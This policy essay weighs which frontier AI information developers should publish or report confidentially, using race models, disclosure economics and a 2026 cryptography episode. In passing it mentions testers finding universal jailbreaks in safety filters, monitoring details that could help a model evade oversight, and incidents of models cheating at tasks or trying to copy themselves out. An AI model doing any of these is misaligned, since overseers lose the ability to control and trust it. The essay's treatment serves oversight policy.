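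The AI gap between the United States and China is small enough for each to worry about the other. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and the lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of how the gap between US and Chinese AI changed during 2026 differ. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, though a state newspaper has an interest in reporting a small gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and other pressures could leave Chinese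 models as much as nine months behind.

Even an accurate number would be hard to interpret. Two models that get almost everything right on an easy test may differ widely on harder work. If the gap is measured in months, the amount of progress it represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. If Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated in November, a seven-month gap represents about as much progress as a fourteen-month gap used to.

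Competition within each country is also close. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, but these results don't suggest that any one company is too far ahead to catch.

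So the gaps look small, and publicity is most dangerous in a decisive race when gaps are small. It is much less clear whether this race is decisive. Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with American models within months, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams in their game often reached the most powerful AI together. That suggests a small lead isn't worth much. But if AI begins to do most AI research, a developer with slightly better models might improve them faster and turn a small lead into a large one. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, so we can't tell whether the race is above or below the switching point.

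Enmity may be high, at least between governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

### What would disclosure add to what rivals already know?

The late 2026 race doesn't exactly match either the public or the private case. Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, and independent groups publish rankings within days or weeks. Rivals can study models with published weights even more closely, and Epoch AI found in May that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January.

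Companies keep the capabilities of their unreleased models mostly private. California's transparency reports come out when rivals are about to test the model anyway. The reports probably barely change anyone's estimate of who is ahead, so they are unlikely either to calm a race or to make it worse in the way Armstrong and his colleagues describe.

A law requiring companies to publish the capabilities of their unreleased models would have larger effects, good or bad. If developers had agreed to slow down, the information would help each check that the others were complying. Without an agreement, a company might learn from it that its closest competitor was about to overtake it. Gan notes that the White House accord on audits sets no limit on speed. Until such a limit exists, such a law seems at least as likely to speed up the race as to slow it down.

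A company can disclose how it tests and guards its models without revealing how good the next one is. In both race models this disclosure would change nothing, because competitors already predict each other's safety levels correctly. But a real company may wrongly assume that its rival has abandoned safety testing and cut its own, and seeing that the rival still tests could remove that reason for cutting. The players' behaviour in the experiment suggests that this might work, but also that evidence of a careless rival would make other companies less careful.

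Learning that a rival is careful could occasionally make a race less safe. In the example with a gap of 0.45, a follower that discovered the leader had a safety level of 0.8 would realise that it could overtake. This is a serious danger only when precautions slow development a lot. Publishing safety methods reduces the danger, because rivals can then copy effective safeguards that slow them down less.

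A company can't always describe a model's safety without revealing its capabilities. For example, when Anthropic explained why it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, it also revealed how well the model could hack. A company could reveal less by publishing its tests, its safeguards, and whether the model crossed a danger threshold, but not the detailed scores. Rivals would still learn something if they heard that a model had crossed a threshold.

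Better safety practice also reduces the risk only so far if the race continues at the same speed. In Gan's example, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety reduces this to about 54%, while a shared rule on the pace of research reduces it to about 4%. These figures depend on pessimistic assumptions about the danger, but the gap suggests that developers could be completely honest about their precautions and still be going too fast.

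## Should disclosure be compulsory, and should it be public?

Premise 5 is that compulsory publication is a better way to inform rivals than voluntary openness or confidential reporting. It combines two choices: whether developers must disclose something, and who may read it. All four combinations already exist. California requires large developers to publish transparency reports and to send confidential summaries to the state. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card although no law required it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the US government, apparently voluntarily, about weaknesses they had found in the cryptography that protects the internet.

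### What compulsion adds and takes away

A developer that volunteers its test results also shows that it is willing to let people read them. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that without a disclosure law 90% of careful developers would publish but only 30% of careless ones would. A rival that sees a developer publish should then raise its estimate of the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 75%, before reading the report. If a law makes every developer publish, the rival learns nothing from the fact that a report exists.

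A rival can still learn from the contents of a compulsory disclosure. Suppose half of developers are careful, and that 90% of careful developers get good test results but only 20% of careless ones do. If everyone reports honestly, a good result raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 82%, so the rival learns more than it did from the voluntary act of disclosing. But if careless developers misreport their results so that 80% of them appear to do well, a good result raises the probability to only 53%. Compulsory disclosure is therefore more useful when someone can detect lies and there is a penalty for lying.

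A law can also make reports comparable, because a regulator can ask every company the same questions at the same time instead of letting each choose its own tests.

Mandatory disclosure can leave room for voluntary signals, because a company can still do more than the law requires, as Anthropic did when it let METR's staff in. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) acknowledges that developers might treat any published standard as a ceiling. It also notes that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it might have to publish what it finds. A law that requires companies to publish test results should therefore also require them to run the tests.

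### Is silence bad news?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing separately, gave a reason to think disclosure might not need to be compulsory. They considered a seller who knows how good his product is and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers know that a seller with a good product would prove it, so they take silence as a sign that the product is bad.

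For example, suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and readers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, readers assume each has the average score, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 therefore gain by revealing their scores. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 60 reveals its score too. That leaves an average of 30, and the developer with 40 does the same. Readers can then work out that the silent developer scored 20. Economists call this *unravelling*.

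Real markets unravel only partly. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States in 1994. Before the change, nearly all the low-fat dressings had labels and many of the fattier ones didn't, as the theory predicts. But the unlabelled dressings varied a good deal in fat content, and the fattiest lost sales once they had to carry a label. Shoppers evidently hadn't fully inferred the fat content from the missing labels.

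Unravelling is even less likely when a developer publishes nothing about a training run, partly because readers don't know whether there is a run to disclose. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a large training run under way, and that a company would announce such a run half the time. If the company is silent, the rival should still think there is an 18% chance of a run. It can't conclude from the silence that the company is hiding one, because most silent companies have nothing to announce.

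The seller in the theory can also prove what he claims. A developer could show inspectors the data centre to prove that it is training a model, but it would struggle to prove that it isn't training one somewhere else.

Disclosure may also hurt the developer that publishes, perhaps by helping its competitors. If the harm to each of the five developers were equivalent to losing 25 points, only those with scores of 80 and 100 would publish. Readers would assign the other three their average score of 40, and the developer with a score of 60 would accept this because proving its score would leave it with 35.

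Even when these problems don't arise, people interpreting a company's silence may disagree about what would count as bad news. Investors may be disappointed that the company isn't training a bigger model, while a rival government may be relieved. People are also often too trusting. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that players didn't assume the worst often enough when others withheld information.

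A law requiring developers to announce every large run can make silence informative again. If 95% complied, silence would lower the rival's estimate of the probability of a run from 30% to 2%. This is probably the best signalling argument for compulsion, and it applies to the information that current laws don't make companies publish. Such a law wouldn't help with secret military runs.

### Who should read it?

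*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) finds "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. It recommends that companies publish information about their systems according to clear standards, with independent checks of their safety claims. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in 2024, and its recommendations helped to shape SB 53.

Publication helps with checking because it lets more people do it. If five officials each have a 20% chance of noticing a mistake in a company's report, the chance that at least one notices is 67%. If 100 outsiders each have only a 3% chance, it is 95%. But this works only if the mistake is visible in what the company publishes. If the company says only that it tested its model and found the risk acceptable, even a large number of readers can't check that claim without seeing the tests.

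The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson make the case for secrecy in international relations. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they point out that a state may know that another is breaking a rule but be unwilling to publish the evidence. Publishing a satellite photograph of a hidden reactor, for example, would show the country that built it how much detail the satellite can capture. A trusted body can solve this problem by acting on the evidence while keeping it secret.

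Carnegie and Carson's main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme, and the agency began to accept intelligence from its members. Carnegie and Carson found that as the agency got better at protecting this intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The Cold War ended at about the same time, so it is harder to know how much of the fall was due to the agency. They also warn that this arrangement gives extra influence to the states that supply the intelligence.

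In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule. A state that learns several others are cheating may conclude that the rule is failing and start cheating too. They found that American officials sometimes kept quiet about other countries' nuclear programmes for this reason.

The same thing could happen with AI. If California announced that four of six large developers were ignoring their own safety frameworks, the other two might decide that keeping to theirs was a waste of money. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who had been careful were much more likely to take risks after seeing a rival do so. But customers and voters can't punish violations that officials conceal.

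Confidential reporting has a more basic weakness as a signal, because a summary that only California's emergency office can read does nothing to reassure Beijing. But a government that wants to reassure a rival can inform it without informing the public. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. These notices were compulsory and went to the government that most needed them. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September 2026 could serve the same purpose.

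### The cryptography findings of 2026

A recent case shows that choosing between publication and secrecy can be difficult. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. Most of the internet still uses older methods that a large quantum computer could break, and governments want everyone to move to *post-quantum* methods, which rely on different problems. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in some of this mathematics.

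At first the results were public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication gave criminals nothing to exploit. It also let outsiders check the work. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the full attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it works. The AES result is harder to verify because, even if a computer checks the proof, an expert may have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

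Other findings did affect cryptography in use, and the companies took them to the government instead. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

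ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the federal bodies responsible for cyber policy, codebreaking and civilian cybersecurity, told the public on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told these operators in its guidance to remove several older methods, including some that many websites use.

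Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had consulted the government about "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

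There were good reasons to withhold the methods. Nobody can fix a mathematical weakness in an algorithm with an overnight software update, because users have to replace the algorithm everywhere they use it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which had known about the problem for some time, don't expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods before then would help anyone who wanted to read other people's messages.

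Withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to defend. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what happened when experts had only hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA wanted to remove and inferred that someone might have found an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, heard from a source that this type was "broken". People who knew the facts had apparently promised to keep quiet.

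Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. An unrelated Anthropic paper, published two days before the government's announcement, added to the confusion. Everyone knew that the companies had bad news, so some assumed the worst, much as Grossman and Milgrom would have predicted. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

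Keeping the algorithms' names secret probably gave less protection than it seemed to. The names would have shown attackers where to look, but attackers could read the NSA's list just as Valsorda could.

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration also asked the companies to pause their work on this problem, partly because officials feared China could steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. The joint statement on 5 December didn't mention a pause. Two days later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and that new rules could require researchers to have security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings.

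Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, thinks slowing research is a mistake because mathematical discoveries won't necessarily stay within one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She does accept that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. She has a financial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is still good. If Chinese researchers can find the same weaknesses, an American pause mainly gives defenders less warning.

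The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks into foreign ones. A Chinese official who saw American companies privately telling the NSA about flaws in encryption that China also uses might reasonably suspect that the agency would exploit them. Soghoian points out that outsiders don't know whether the NSA had already found the flaws and kept them secret for its own use. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide when the government may keep such a secret.

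Full publication would have been a more convincing signal of restraint, because a government that wanted to use the flaw for spying would be reluctant to let everyone fix it. But criminals could also have used the flaw until everyone had fixed it. The public advice to switch to post-quantum methods was a reasonable compromise, since Chinese organisations can follow it too, and the NSA will be able to read less of their traffic if they do. The pause, however, could not reassure anyone abroad while it was secret.

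### What to publish, item by item

The case for publication differs for each kind of information, so "transparency" is too broad to support or oppose as a whole. For models that companies use internally for sensitive work such as AI research, Charnock and colleagues generally recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted assessors. The table applies this approach to seven items and takes more account of rivals than they do.

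| Item | Publish | Report confidentially |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Rough total for each released model | Share going to internal models |
| Start of a run | Nothing until the run is over | Notice before it begins |
| Capability results | Scores of released models | Scores of unreleased models |
| Safety tests | Methods, and results once the company has fixed any flaws | Details of safeguards, and flaws it hasn't fixed |
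| Internal deployment | Types of task and degree of human control | Exact workflows |
| Reasons for release | Limits set in advance, and whether the model met them | The evidence behind the decision |
| Incidents | What happened, once it is safe to say | Immediate report with technical detail |

Disclosing the total computing power behind a released model is fairly harmless. It helps foreign governments estimate the size of a company's effort, but competitors can already test the finished model. The share of computing that goes to internal models is more sensitive. It is a useful sign of how quickly a company is automating its research, but Charnock and colleagues recognise that competitors who saw it jump might speed up their own automation. They suggest publishing only rough or adjusted figures, and giving any details that might make a race worse to regulators or to assessors bound by confidentiality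 agreements.

**Start of a run.** As with the capabilities of unreleased models, announcing a training run would mostly help rivals that had already agreed to slow down. Thieves would also learn when there would be something new to steal. A regulator could receive the notice at once and publish it later, but the delay would remove most of the notice's value as a warning, because the run might be over by then. If the United States and China ever agree on a limit, they would do better to exchange these notices directly, since they can compare them without publishing them.

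**Capability results.** Charnock and colleagues favor publishing more capability results before release than the table proposes. One of their four priorities is that companies disclose broadly how their internal models differ from the public ones, for example if an internal model is suddenly much better at hacking. They also want companies to report scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They think the danger of encouraging a race is small, but the race models give more reason to worry, at least when competitors are close.

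A regulator should certainly have the scores of unreleased models. It could keep them confidential but make an exception when the public needs a warning, even though rivals would learn something from the warning.

The argument for publication is strongest for safety tests, because even the company that publishes a safety method benefits when competitors copy it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training a model to behave well and the safeguards that catch a model or user who misbehaves. A company can usually describe the training without creating a security problem, but a detailed account of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, and future models might read the account too.

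Companies can still let outsiders test the safeguards in private. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", which work on many requests. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Publishing the flaws before the companies fixed them would have helped attackers.

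Two of the most informative facts about a company's internal use of AI are how long its models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The company could publish both without revealing how its systems work. They would help a foreign government judge how far AI research has been automated and whether people still control it. The answers may embarrass the company, but that is a poor reason to withhold them.

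Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in the document that accompanies a new model. The report would come every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Reports tied to releases would miss much of this work. The companies already publish some facts of this kind. Anthropic, for example, said that its staff reported being about four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

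**Reasons for release.** A company's explanation of why it released or withheld a model seems to come closest to showing its intentions, which are what a rival wants to know. But any company can say it weighed the risks carefully, so the explanation is more credible if the company said beforehand which test results would stop a release. Publishing this information hardly helps attackers and helps rivals only a little.

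The American government may be wasting a chance to signal restraint. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Foreign governments would have good evidence of restraint if they could see that officials had stopped American companies from releasing dangerous models. Publishing the number of models rejected or pulled back each year, with a general reason for each decision, would reveal little about how to build them. It might also reveal that officials were keeping some of the models for their own use, which would not reassure foreign governments.

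**Incidents.** Prompt incident reports let other companies look for the same problem. Charnock and colleagues would include cases in which a model cheats seriously at a task or tries to copy itself outside the company, which would help outsiders judge how often these dangers occur. Admissions of failure are also easier to believe than announcements of success. But technical details may help attackers until the company has fixed the flaw, and a long list of violations could have the discouraging effect that Carnegie and Carson describe. A regulator could receive the details immediately and publish an account later. If an incident might look like an attack from abroad, the government should tell its rival at once, whatever it decides to tell the public.

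All of these reports are hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could understate its risks if nobody else can examine its models, but they think it has little incentive to mislead because its written statements could be used against it later. That seems too optimistic given how small California's fines are. Confidential reporting can make verification easier, because an assessor who promises secrecy can examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion, as METR does.

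### Reasons that don't depend on foreign rivals

Most of the reasons people give for disclosure laws would still apply if no foreign government ever read the reports. One is accountability. Companies are making decisions that could harm people who have no say in them, and those people can't object to decisions they don't know about. Accountability favours publishing a document even when it is useless as a signal. A company's policy on who may use its internal models might not interest Beijing, but it matters to a citizen worried about a few executives controlling a very powerful system.

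Governments also need evidence to make sensible policy. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate it, including systems for reporting harm after a model's release, because even good safety rules won't prevent every accident. They think such reports could show where existing regulators have the power to act and where they need more. This is a strong reason to make disclosure compulsory, since officials can't compare companies if the worst ones stay silent. The reason to make it public is weaker because officials can learn from confidential reports, though outside researchers may notice things that officials miss.

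A warning, by contrast, has to be public. The NSA could keep the details of the cryptographic weaknesses secret, but it couldn't ask thousands of organisations to replace their encryption without telling them there was a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI supported that warning, but the flaws were in mathematics that other people had developed. A company whose own model was the source of the danger would have more to lose by speaking up, so the law should not let it decide when to warn the public.
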